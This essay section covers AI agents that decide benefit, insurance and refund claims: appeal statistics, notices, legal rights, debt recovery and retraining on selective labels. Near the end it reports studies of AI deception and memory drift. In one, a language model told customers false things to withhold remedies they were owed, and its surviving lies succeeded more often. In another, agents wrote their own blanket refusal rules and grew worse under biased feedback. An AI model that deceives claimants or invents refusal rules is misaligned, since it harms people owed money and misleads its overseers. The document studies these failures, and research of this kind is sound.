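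The Commonwealth Fund's *How Health Insurance Coverage Denials Affect Americans* draws on a 2025 survey of 4,589 privately insured adults. One in five said an insurer had refused to cover care for them or a family member in the past year, and about half of them had appealed. Many of the others thought an appeal would make no difference, doubted they had a right to one, or didn't know whom to contact.

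The survey's appeal rate is more than four times the Medicare Advantage rate, probably because people count an angry phone call as a challenge and official figures leave such calls out. People in the survey who challenged a refusal also got worse results than those who appealed in Medicare Advantage. Of those who challenged a refusal before treatment, 30% got the care their doctor had recommended and a quarter got approval for something else. Some patients in the survey's focus groups said hospitals or doctors had threatened to send their unpaid bills to debt collectors while they waited for the insurer's answer.

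In a study of 51,299 health insurance claims denied from 2017 to 2019, Michal Horný and colleagues found that patients with household incomes below $50,000, or their doctors, were less likely to contest a denial than those with higher incomes (UMass Amherst, *Low-income Patients Experience Greatest Financial Burden From Health Insurance Claim Denials*). When they did contest one, they won about 48% of the time, compared with 52% for households above $100,000 (OR Manager, *Low-income patients face uphill battle overturning insurance claim denials, study shows*, 2025).

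Patients from racial and ethnic minorities contested fewer denials than white patients but won more often. The researchers suggest that some minority patients may have contested only the most obvious mistakes. An auditor who saw only the appeals could conclude that the insurer treated minority patients' claims worse, or that its appeals process favoured them, even if the difference came from which denials patients chose to contest.

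Hospitals and doctors pursue denied claims much more persistently than patients do, because they have billing staff and their own income is at stake. Weinreb and Landon (2026), in *Variation in medical claim denials*, tracked 234 million bills from 2019. Insurers eventually paid between 46% and 73% of the value they had first denied, depending on the type of insurance and service. Weinreb and Landon call this the overturn rate, but it is a share of all denials, not of appeals. They also counted any resubmission as an appeal, so many of the successes were probably corrected bills.

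Even among professionals, those with fewer resources did worse. Insurers initially denied 13.6% of the value of bills from clinicians with the most low-income patients, compared with 9.2% for other clinicians. They also reversed a smaller share of the first group's denials. Hospital inpatient bills showed the same pattern, but hospitals serving poorer patients got a larger share of their outpatient denials reversed. The data don't include the reasons for denial, so some of the gap could come from poor billing or unnecessary care.

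British disability claimants have to ask the DWP to reconsider a decision before they can appeal to an independent tribunal. Between 2013 and 2020, 780,000 people asked for a PIP decision to be reconsidered and got no change, and only 46% of them went on to appeal, according to JUSTICE's *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making*. Claimants still won 63% of PIP appeals between July and September 2025, though the queue had almost quadrupled in four years, according to Benefits and Work's *More PIP appeals fail as waiting list quadruples in 4 years*.

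DWP's *PIP Mandatory Reconsiderations* (2026) draws on interviews with 37 claimants, too few to show how common their experiences are. Some who didn't challenge their decision were satisfied with it, while others were exhausted or expected to lose. One person who did challenge theirs spent about an hour and three-quarters on hold. Another went to work while sick because that was the only place they could print the form. These obstacles filter people by health and equipment, which have little to do with whether a claim is valid, and they may stop those who most need a disability benefit.

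### Appeals written by AI, and answered by it

AI has made a good appeal letter much cheaper. iHeart's *AI Helps Woman Win Appeal Over Health Insurance Denial* (2025) describes a Pennsylvania woman who lost two appeals over a brand-name attention-deficit drug, then won the third with an 11-page letter from Counterforce Health, a free AI service. She had also taken her case to the state's insurance regulator, so the letter may not have been the reason she won.

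Claimable, which uses AI for appeals and charges about $50 for each, says about 80% of them succeed, according to TIME (2026). That is no higher than the rate for all Medicare Advantage appeals, but well above the rate privately insured patients reported in the Commonwealth Fund survey. PYMNTS's *Insurance Denials Meet Their Match in AI-Powered Appeals* notes that Claimable handles only 28 conditions, and people who pay $50 presumably think they have a strong case, so without a comparison group nobody can tell how much the AI helped. IntuitionLabs, itself a software vendor, advises treating such figures as marketing.

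*AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* (2026) is a more careful test, although it covers requests for approval rather than appeals. Three commercial models wrote letters for 45 scenarios that doctors had checked. Each model's average score was above 97%, and the researchers found no invented clinical facts. But the letters lacked six kinds of administrative content that insurers need, so a patient with an excellent medical argument could still be refused over missing paperwork. The researchers didn't test whether insurers would approve the letters.

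Easier appeals will also change what the overturn rate means. Suppose an agent issues 1,000 denials, of which 130 are wrong. At first, people appeal 80 of the wrongful denials and 20 of the correct ones, and the overturn rate is 80%. Then AI makes appealing almost effortless, and people appeal all 130 wrongful denials and 520 correct ones. The overturn rate falls to 20%, although the agent is as accurate as before and 50 more people have got what they were owed. The drop could be mistaken for an improvement in the agent's decisions or a flood of frivolous appeals.

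The payer now has 650 appeals to decide instead of 100, which gives it a strong reason to use AI too. Nevada's unemployment agency already has software that drafts recommendations on appeals, but there is little evidence on how accurate such systems are. *Health Insurance Coverage Rule Interpretation Corpus* (2025) proposes models that would predict which appeals deserve to succeed, so that regulators could hear urgent cases sooner and audit reviewers' decisions. Sorting the queue this way seems reasonable as long as a low score is never grounds for refusing an appeal. If the agent that denied a claim also decides the appeal, it will probably repeat any mistake it made, so a person who hasn't seen its reasoning should decide instead.

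### A notice the claimant can answer

An appeal is hard to write if the claimant doesn't know what to dispute. A usable notice gives the rule, the facts the agent relied on and where they came from, and a practical way to correct them. For example, a notice that reads "your earnings were too high" gives a reason but almost nothing to check. A better one would explain:

- **The rule:** nobody who earns more than $400 in a week can receive benefit for that week.
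- **The facts:** the agency recorded earnings of $620 for the week of 5 May. It took the $8,060 that the employer reported for April to June and divided it by 13.
- **The correction:** the claimant can send a payslip or ask the agency to call the employer. The notice includes a form, a phone number, the deadline and how to get more time.

Someone who didn't work that week could see the mistake immediately. A notice like this would have shown people that Robodebt had averaged their income.

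Several of the DWP's interviewees thought their letters left out too much of what they had told the assessor, and some couldn't remember seeing that they could challenge the decision. In 2023 advisers reported that the department's reconsideration letters for PIP had changed to what CPAG's *Mandatory Reconsideration in 2024* calls "standardised decision reasoning". Language models could easily write more personal letters, but they can invent reasons, as the refund tests showed. The deployer should have ordinary software copy the rule and the facts from the case record, and use the model only to put them into plain language.

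### Why an explanation may not be enough

Stewart's *Beyond Explanation* (2026) argues that people need evidence as well as reasons. Someone who learns that their risk score was 0.73 may understand the decision, but can't check the score or compare it with other people's. Stewart collected 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions in 19 countries. Of the 120 that had ended, people succeeded in 101 of the 109 (93%) where they could examine at least some evidence about the system, and in one of the 11 (9%) where they couldn't. That one case was about California's mass freeze of unemployment claims, and public anger contributed more to its success than any legal argument.

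The quality of the explanation made almost no difference. Among people with access to evidence, 94% succeeded whether they got a detailed explanation or none. All four people who got a detailed explanation of the decision but had no access to evidence lost.

Stewart acknowledges that these numbers don't show that access causes people to win. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, and strong cases are more likely to persuade a judge to order disclosure. The coding adds to the problem, because in borderline cases Stewart counted people as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable claim about the system, and people who can do that already have a better case. A settlement also had to reach $50,000 to count as a success, so the study provides little evidence about someone appealing a $300 refusal.

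Stewart proposes letting people resubmit their own case up to 50 times with different details to see whether the result changes. The system's inner workings would stay secret. A claimant refused over an undated receipt could find out whether a date would have mattered. But a forger could use the same process to learn which receipts the agent accepts, so Stewart would allow only licensed representatives to run the tests where fraud detection is involved. With a language-model agent, people would also need to run each version of the case several times.

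### Legal rights to a human and a reason

In the EU, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally forbids software from making decisions alone when they have legal or similarly serious effects. It allows exceptions for consent, contracts and decisions that a law authorises. Under the first two, the person can still demand that a human step in, give their side and contest the result. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. So a deployer probably can't avoid Article 22 by having a clerk approve whatever the agent recommends. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the court added that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of how the system used their data, and that a formula alone isn't enough.

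The EU's AI Act also creates a right to an explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The right covers high-risk systems, including those that decide public benefits, but not ordinary shop refunds. It was originally due to start in August 2026, but in 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, so deployers may need to check which date applies to their systems.

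The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the rule on automated decisions that Britain had inherited from the GDPR. Organisations may now let software make more decisions alone, but they must tell people about significant ones, let them respond and contest the result, and bring in a human on request. Stricter limits still apply to sensitive data such as health records, which affects claims for disability benefits and medical insurance.

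The US has no general right of this kind. People refused public benefits can usually get a hearing, and several states require a clinician to make medical denials. Most privately insured patients can appeal to the insurer and then to an independent reviewer whose decision is binding. But federal rules limit independent review to disputes over medical necessity, and only 5% of denials were made on that ground in one study that the Commonwealth Fund cites. Since 2026, a federal rule has required Medicare Advantage plans and some other insurers to give a specific reason when they refuse a request.

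All these rights work only if someone uses them. As Ho and colleagues point out, a few determined plaintiffs can't keep a system lawful when it decides millions of claims.

### Taking money back after the payer's own mistake

A recipient who didn't cause an overpayment has often spent it on rent or food by the time the payer notices. They may also have trusted the payer's figure and so turned down extra work or not applied for another benefit. Recovery can't undo those choices, so it can leave the recipient worse off than if the payer had paid the right amount from the start.

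Under the invented figures from the section on costs, taking back $1,000 saves taxpayers $1,300. A recipient who isn't in need loses $1,000, so recovery does $300 of net good before the cost of collecting. If the recipient is in need, the same loss counts as $2,000, and recovery does $700 of net harm. This supports waiving the debt for honest people who would struggle to repay. Waiving every debt would be a mistake, because people would then have no reason to report an error in their favour.

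The US Social Security Administration can waive an overpayment if the recipient wasn't at fault and repaying would cause hardship or be unfair. But recipients usually have to ask for a waiver, and in 2025 the agency raised the share it withholds by default from 10% to 50% of a monthly retirement or disability payment. States generally have to pursue food assistance overpayments even when their own staff caused them, though they can't claim for anything overpaid more than six years before they discovered the error.

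Britain is stricter. The Department for Work and Pensions can recover an overpayment of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, even when the department alone caused the error. It can also deduct debts from later benefits after the normal six-year limit on court action has passed. The department can waive a debt, and in *K v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2023) the High Court ruled that it had acted unlawfully by refusing to waive one. It had repeatedly assured the claimant that she was entitled to the money before demanding about £8,600 back.

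Private payers also face limits. In English law, a customer who spent a mistaken refund in good faith may not have to return all of it. California stops health plans from withdrawing an approval after a doctor has relied on it in good faith to treat the patient.

An agent can find overpayments, but a person should decide whether to demand the money back, and only a person should allege fraud. Deductions should wait until any appeal is over and should leave the claimant enough to live on. The deployer should set a time limit for recovering overpayments to honest claimants, even where the law doesn't. A limit gives the payer a good reason to find errors early. An error of £80 a month adds up to £240 after three months and £4,800 after five years.

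## Using outcomes to retrain the agent

A deployer learns from appeals, audits and recoveries that some of its agent's decisions were wrong, and it will want to train the next version on what it learned. But most decisions never get checked, and the agent's own choices largely determine which ones do.

Researchers call this problem selective labels. A label is the true answer for a past case, and a model learns to predict these answers. Labels are selective when a decision affects whether anyone finds out the answer. A bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it makes the loan, and a company that blocks a card payment never learns whether the cardholder would have disputed it. In benefits and insurance, even approval doesn't reveal the answer, because a wrongful grant looks like any other payment until someone audits it. A wrongful denial also looks correct unless the claimant appeals.

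### How missing outcomes harden a lean

The mistakes a bank sees are mostly loans it should have refused. When a borrower defaults, the bank's next model learns to refuse similar people, but when the bank refuses someone who would have repaid, its records don't show the mistake. *Fair Classification with Partial Feedback* (Keswani, Mehrotra and Celis, 2024) describes how this can compound a bias. When an early model overestimates the risk of lending to one group, that group gets fewer loans, the bank collects less evidence about it, and later models can repeat or worsen the mistake.

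In benefits, retraining can strengthen an agent's lean toward either granting or denying claims. Suppose an agency gets 1,000 claims a year that rely on handwritten payslips, and 600 of them are valid. The first version of its agent can't tell which ones are valid, so it grants half at random. Auditors catch 80 of the 200 wrongful grants, and of the 300 people wrongly denied, 36 appeal and win. The agency corrects those records, assumes that every other decision was right, and trains the next version on the resulting records.

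The corrected records show 456 valid claims (500 − 80 + 36), so the retrained agent estimates that such a claim has a 46% chance of being valid, when the true chance is 60%. If it grants only claims with at least a 50% chance of being valid, it now denies all 1,000. If 12% of the people wrongly denied appeal and win, as before, the next set of records shows 72 valid claims, or 7%.

If the agency had no auditors, the first set of records would have listed 536 claims as valid. The new agent would have granted all 1,000, nobody would have had anything to appeal, and the records would then have listed every claim as valid. The two cases differ only in how decisions are checked, which is one more reason to worry about rules like SNAP's that penalise errors in payments but not in denials.

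Counting an unappealed denial as correct is the same mistake as counting an untested patient as healthy. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) discusses models trained on hospital records that do the latter. Doctors test women too rarely for heart disease, so such a model may recommend even fewer tests for women.

### When everyone qualifies and the model rejects 90%

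Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, show how badly this can go even in a simple case. In their example, every loan applicant would repay. The applicants differ in one characteristic, which is −1 for 90% of them and +1 for the other 10%. The model scores each applicant by multiplying this value by a weight, from zero to some maximum, and accepts anyone who scores zero or more. It also converts the score into an estimated chance of repayment.

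| Weight | Estimated chance for the 10% | Estimated chance for the 90% | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | Everyone |
| 1 | 73% | 27% | Only the 10% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.7% | Only the 10% |

Suppose the bank starts with a weight of 1. It accepts 10% of applicants, and they all repay. A higher weight fits those results better because it raises the predicted chance of repayment for the people who repaid, so retraining raises the weight to its maximum, say 5. The model was already rejecting the other 90%, but it now gives them a 0.7% chance of repaying instead of 27%. If the bank could have seen everyone's outcome, retraining would have cut the weight to zero and the bank would have accepted every applicant.

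The example is deliberately crude. Its model can't use a negative weight, which would have suited the 90%, and it has no constant term that could raise everyone's score. Most real models are less constrained, so retraining has more room to correct them. But the bank in the example would see no warning sign, because every loan it makes is repaid and its model's accuracy on those loans keeps improving.

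### Training for the worst case

Valdrighi and colleagues propose keeping rejected applicants in the training data. The bank has their applications but doesn't know whether they would have repaid, so it sets a lowest and a highest plausible chance of repayment for each applicant. Training then penalises the model roughly as if the true chance were whichever of the two makes its prediction look worse. For accepted applicants, training uses the real outcomes.

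If the bank knows nothing about a rejected applicant, the range runs from 0% to 100%, and the prediction with the smallest worst-case penalty is 50%. That would be sensible for an agent that decides claims, because a claim with an even chance of being valid should usually go to a reviewer.

The bank can narrow the range by looking at similar people it accepted. It has to assume that the chance of repayment changes by no more than a fixed amount for each unit of difference between two applicants. If that amount is 15 percentage points, and accepted applicants two units away repay 80% of the time, the rejected applicant's chance is at least 50%.

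Valdrighi and colleagues tested the method in a lending simulation based on real credit scores, retraining the model 400 times. Their final model came closer than any of the alternatives to the model trained on everyone's outcomes. Reusing data from earlier rounds worked no better than training on the latest accepted applicants alone. Setting the fixed amount 50% too high or too low barely changed the average loss.

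The method's weakness is that a bank with a fixed cutoff can't learn the right amount from accepted applicants alone. In most of the experiments, the researchers assumed they knew it. In one, they estimated it from a small group of applicants accepted at random, so a bank using the method probably needs to approve some applicants at random anyway.

### Letting some blocked payments through

Payment companies have used random approvals for years. Manapat (2018), in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, explains why the payments company Stripe started using them. A year after Stripe began blocking suspicious payments, it trained a new fraud model the same way as the old one, and the new model was much worse. Manapat mainly blames the training data, which no longer included the payments the old model had blocked, though criminals also change their methods.

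Stripe's simplest remedy was to let through 5% of the payments it would otherwise have blocked. In Manapat's made-up example, the model flags 100,000 payments. The company releases 5,000 of them at random, and 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent and 1,000 legitimate. Each released payment stands for 20 flagged ones, so about 20,000 of the flagged payments are legitimate. The company couldn't have discovered this from the payments it normally allows. When it trains the next model, it counts each released payment 20 times.

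A company can spend less by releasing more payments near the cutoff, where it is least sure, and hardly any of the riskiest ones. But if it releases only one in 10,000 of the riskiest payments, each counts 10,000 times in its estimates, and Stripe found that a single one could make the estimates jump. The company also has to wait for results, because cardholders may take two months to notice a fraudulent charge. Manapat therefore leaves out the most recent 60 days. An agency should likewise be wary of counting last month's denials as correct just because nobody has appealed yet.

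Other companies have similar arrangements. *Challenging Gradient Boosted Decision Trees with Tabular Transformers for Fraud Detection* (2024) describes a control group at the travel site Booking.com that supplies unbiased training data. A larger group improves the model but adds cost and risk. *TRIDENT-Seq* (2026) reports that Ant International compared the scores of three fraud models on payments to small businesses before using any of them to block payments, because a blocked payment can't produce a chargeback. The 0.5% of payments that the new model ranked riskiest contained about 30% of the bad ones, compared with 7% and 17% for the other two models.

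*SR-Fraud* (2026) tested a language-model agent that learns from outcomes. Earlier checks had already allowed all 16,140 payments in the test, so the results can't show whether the agent would have allowed legitimate payments that those checks blocked.

### How much to experiment, and at whose expense

*Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) works out how long a lender should keep experimenting if all applicants look alike and it doesn't know how many will repay. A lender that values money today more than money later should start out lenient, become stricter as evidence builds up, and stop lending if the results look bad enough. After an unlucky start, it can therefore end up rejecting people who would have repaid, and it will never find out. A lender that cares only about its long-run average should always accept some applicants, however bad the record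 looks.

Wei's model assigns no loss to a rejection, since that loss can't be estimated from the data. A benefit agency that used the same calculation would ignore the harm of a wrongful denial, so it would stop granting some types of claim too early.

Keswani and colleagues cap the share of grants that can turn out to be wrong. Suppose the cap is 10%, and a bank makes 900 loans to familiar kinds of applicant, of which 45 go bad. It could lend to another 50 people it knows little about and stay within the cap even if all 50 defaulted (95 bad loans out of 950). Some earlier schemes accepted everyone at first, which a bank would be unlikely to agree to. On two standard datasets, one on incomes and one on credit, the capped approach improved results for every group with little loss.

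The payer usually bears the cost of a random approval, and the claimant gains, so the practice is fairly easy to defend, with some exceptions. In online shopping, missed fraud harms sellers as well as the platform (*Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, 2026), so a platform that releases suspicious payments to improve its model should cover the sellers' losses. An insurer shouldn't approve risky surgery at random. And a public agency may have no legal power to pay a claim it believes is invalid.

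Benefit agencies seldom need random approvals, because a reviewer can usually find out without paying first whether a worker lost their job. The answer is the same whether or not the agency pays. By contrast, nobody can find out whether a blocked payment would have led to a dispute, because the payment never happened.

### Why random denials are not the mirror image

A strict agent can learn from random grants, but a lenient one doesn't need random denials, because its deployer can audit claims after paying them. Suppose a deployer denied 100 claims that its agent would have granted, and 97 of them were valid. If 12% of those 97 people appealed and won, about 85 would never get their money. The deployer would learn little, since people with valid claims often don't appeal. If it paid the same 100 claims and then audited them, it would find the three wrongful grants without withholding money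 from the other 97 people.

The two experiments also differ in who agrees to them. A payer that grants doubtful claims at random chooses to risk its own money. Random denials put the risk on claimants who never agreed to it and may lose their homes as a result. The deployer should never deny claims at random, even if it plans to repay people afterwards.

### Using officials who disagree

An agency that still has human officials may be able to learn from the differences between them. A lenient official might have approved someone whom a strict one refused. If the agency assigns claims more or less at random, these differences work like an experiment, as Chen, Li and Mao (2025) explain in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*.

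Suppose two officials each get 1,000 similar claims at random, and the agency audits everything they grant. The strict official grants 600, of which 570 are valid, and the lenient one grants 800, of which 690 are valid. If the lenient official would have granted every claim the strict one did, the extra 200 grants include 120 valid claims. So at least 120 of the strict official's 400 denials were probably wrong.

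Nobody knows how many of the 200 claims that even the lenient official denied were valid, so the total number of valid claims could be anywhere from 690 to 890 in each 1,000. Chen and colleagues give conditions under which the data yield a single figure, but they consider those conditions too strong for most purposes. They also show how to train a model on the range.

The method is cheap, and it adds no unfairness because chance already determines who decides each claim. But it doesn't work if managers send the hardest claims to the strictest official. It also stops producing new evidence once a single agent has replaced all the officials.

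### Guessing the missing answers

Other researchers fill in the missing labels with estimates. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) suggests that if experts almost always refuse a certain kind of case, the model should treat refusal as the right answer. The researchers tested this on calls to a child-abuse hotline in Pennsylvania, using only the first referral for each of 47,305 children. The method made little difference to accuracy on the real data, which included few calls that staff were almost certain to reject, but it made a large difference when the researchers altered the data to include many such calls.

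The assumption is that experts who agree are right, but De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that the experts may instead share a bias. The assumption is much worse for automated decisions, because software applies a faulty rule with perfect consistency. An agency that used this method on Robodebt's records would have trained its next model to average people's income.

Chang and Wiens start with a model trained only on patients who had a test. The model estimates the test results for everyone else, and the researchers retrain it on the combined data, allowing for how likely each patient was to be tested. They repeat this until the estimates settle. In simulations and on hospital data about sepsis, their method reduced bias between groups without making the model less accurate. But it can't learn about kinds of patients whom doctors never test. In Valdrighi and colleagues' lending simulation,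 where the bank never accepted anyone below the cutoff, Chang and Wiens's method did worse than the worst-case method.

Guessing costs almost nothing and requires no experiments on people. But a wrong guess can enter the training data as if it were a verified answer, and the people it harms have no way of knowing.

### Training on audited denials

| Remedy | Main cost | Who bears the risk | When it fails |
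|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case training | Expert time, more cases sent to reviewers | Claimants, if the ranges are wrong | Nobody has reliable outcomes for similar cases |
| Random approvals | Wrongful grants | The payer, and sometimes sellers or patients | Approval doesn't reveal the answer |
| Differences between officials | Auditing their grants | Nobody new | Claims aren't assigned at random |
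| Guessed labels | Very little | Claimants like those the system has always denied | Past decisions share a bias |
| Random audits of denials | Staff time | Hardly anyone | Reviewers can't establish the facts |

For benefits, insurance and most refunds, random audits of denials are the best of these. They show whether the people the agent denied should have been approved, which would otherwise go unchecked, and anyone they find was wrongly denied gets paid. In the earlier audit example, reviewers found 52 wrongful denials in a sample of 400. At $50 a review, the sample costs $20,000. If correcting a wrongful denial undoes half of its $400 harm, the 52 corrections are worth $10,400, before counting any improvement in the agent.

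A deployer that trains on audited cases has to weight them, as Stripe does. The same audit covered 400 of 5,000 denials and 400 of 45,000 grants, so each audited denial represents 12.5 denials and each audited grant represents 112.5 grants. Without the weights, an agent trained on the 800 cases would learn that 55% of claims are valid, instead of about 89%, and would deny far too many. The deployer should also keep some audited cases out of training to test the new version.

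### Rewards that have nothing to do with entitlement

Language-model agents often learn from a reward as well as from labelled cases. The developer scores whole conversations, and training makes the agent more likely to do whatever scored well. The scores that are easiest to collect are very weak evidence of whether the claimant was entitled to the money.

Rewarding the agent for customer satisfaction encourages it to grant claims. If customers rate a refund 4.5 out of 5 and a refusal 2, whether or not the claim was valid, the agent gains 2.5 points by granting an invalid one. If it is rewarded for savings instead, it has a reason to deny valid claims. When one in ten customers wrongly refused a $60 refund gets it by complaining, each wrongful denial still saves $54 on average. A reward for fewer escalations discourages the agent from passing doubtful cases to staff. The agent could earn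 that reward by granting those claims, but if it also has to save money, it will do better by discouraging customers from pursuing them.

If the reward combines satisfaction and savings in one score, the agent could still learn to pay the customers who would complain and refuse the ones who wouldn't, even if the two biases cancel out on average. It is better to base the reward on audited cases, where the developer knows the right answer. Training can then reward the agent for accurately estimating the probability that a claim is valid and for telling the claimant the truth. The deployer can decide how to weigh wrongful grants against wrongful denials afterwards, instead of having that weighting built into training.

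### Training for honesty and training for the company

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* includes a direct test of such rewards. Researchers had a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, handle customers who were entitled to a remedy. They trained some copies of the model on conversations in which the customer got the remedy, and others on conversations that ended the way the company preferred. They then tested every copy on new cases, with instructions that gave it a reason to withhold the remedy.

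| Training on the outcome | False claims before | False claims after | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favouring the customer's entitlement | 51% | 40% | −18 to −3 points |
| Favouring the company | 51% | 52% | −8 to +9 points |

Honest training reduced false claims, though the model still made them in two-fifths of cases. None of the company-favouring methods clearly increased false claims. The largest rise was 8 points, in a version rewarded directly for lying, and the interval for that estimate just included zero. Results for a larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, changed in the expected directions, but the test was too small to be conclusive.

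The experiment does not show that rewarding an agent for savings is safe. Only 10% of the original model's conversations ended the way the company wanted, while 49% ended with the customer getting the remedy, so the company-favouring training had far fewer successes to learn from. Training was also brief and limited to small add-ons to each model. A company that trains its agent on millions of real conversations would apply much more pressure.

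More worryingly, when the researchers chose training conversations by whether a judge had detected a lie, the model's remaining lies under neutral instructions succeeded more often. The share that fooled the customer and served the company rose from 41% to about 77%, and it rose almost as much when they chose the honest conversations. These percentages are uncertain because lies are rare under neutral instructions. Still, a deployer that counts only how often its agent lies could miss an increase in how often those lies succeed.

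### Agents that learn from their own notes

An agent can also change without retraining, by saving notes about past cases and consulting them later. *MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models with a mixture of accurate and misleading notes, and some of its customer service examples show how an agent could come to lean towards granting or towards denying.

Several of the lessons agents learn lead to automatic refunds. An agent that remembers refunding lost parcels offers a full refund to a customer who signed for a parcel that was missing one accessory. Another remembers that small refunds saved time, and recommends paying every dispute below 15 to 20 yuan (about $2 to $3) without investigation. Other lessons lead to automatic refusals. After reading forum posts about customers who abuse returns, an agent writes a rule that customers who have returned more than 15% of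 their past orders can't get a refund without sending the item back. Another tells a customer that free earbuds probably have no proper warranty because cheap gifts usually don't.

The rule about frequent returners creates selective labels. Once the agent declines all their requests, it gets no evidence about which of them were honest, and every new refusal goes into its notes as another example to follow.

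Xie and colleagues also simulated users who praised risky shortcuts and criticised careful answers. The table shows how often two of the models gave a bad answer over three rounds of questions, across all seven subjects tested, including health and finance.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, notes only | 49% | 67% | 59% |
| GPT-5, notes and biased feedback | 49% | 73% | 78% |
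| Gemini 2.5 Pro, notes only | 67% | 55% | 55% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, notes and biased feedback | 66% | 72% | 80% |

The researchers wrote the misleading notes to be persuasive, so ordinary notes should do less damage. Both models are also more than a year old. The more useful finding is that Gemini 2.5 Pro got steadily worse with the feedback, although it improved after the first round without it. Real customers give biased feedback too, since they tend to thank an agent for a refund whether or not they were owed one.

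Warning the models to be careful helped much less than giving them tools to check facts online and correct their notes. With the tools, GPT-5's rate of bad answers in the first round fell from 49% to 16%. But under biased feedback the rate rose to 46% by the third round, so we can't rely on an agent to keep its own notes accurate.

A deployer can keep a decision out of the agent's memory until an audit or appeal has confirmed it, and only then save the case as an example. Notes about an individual claim, such as which documents have arrived, do little harm. A note that would change how the agent treats a whole class of claimants is a change of policy, so a person should approve it and the deployer should rerun its paired tests before the agent uses it.
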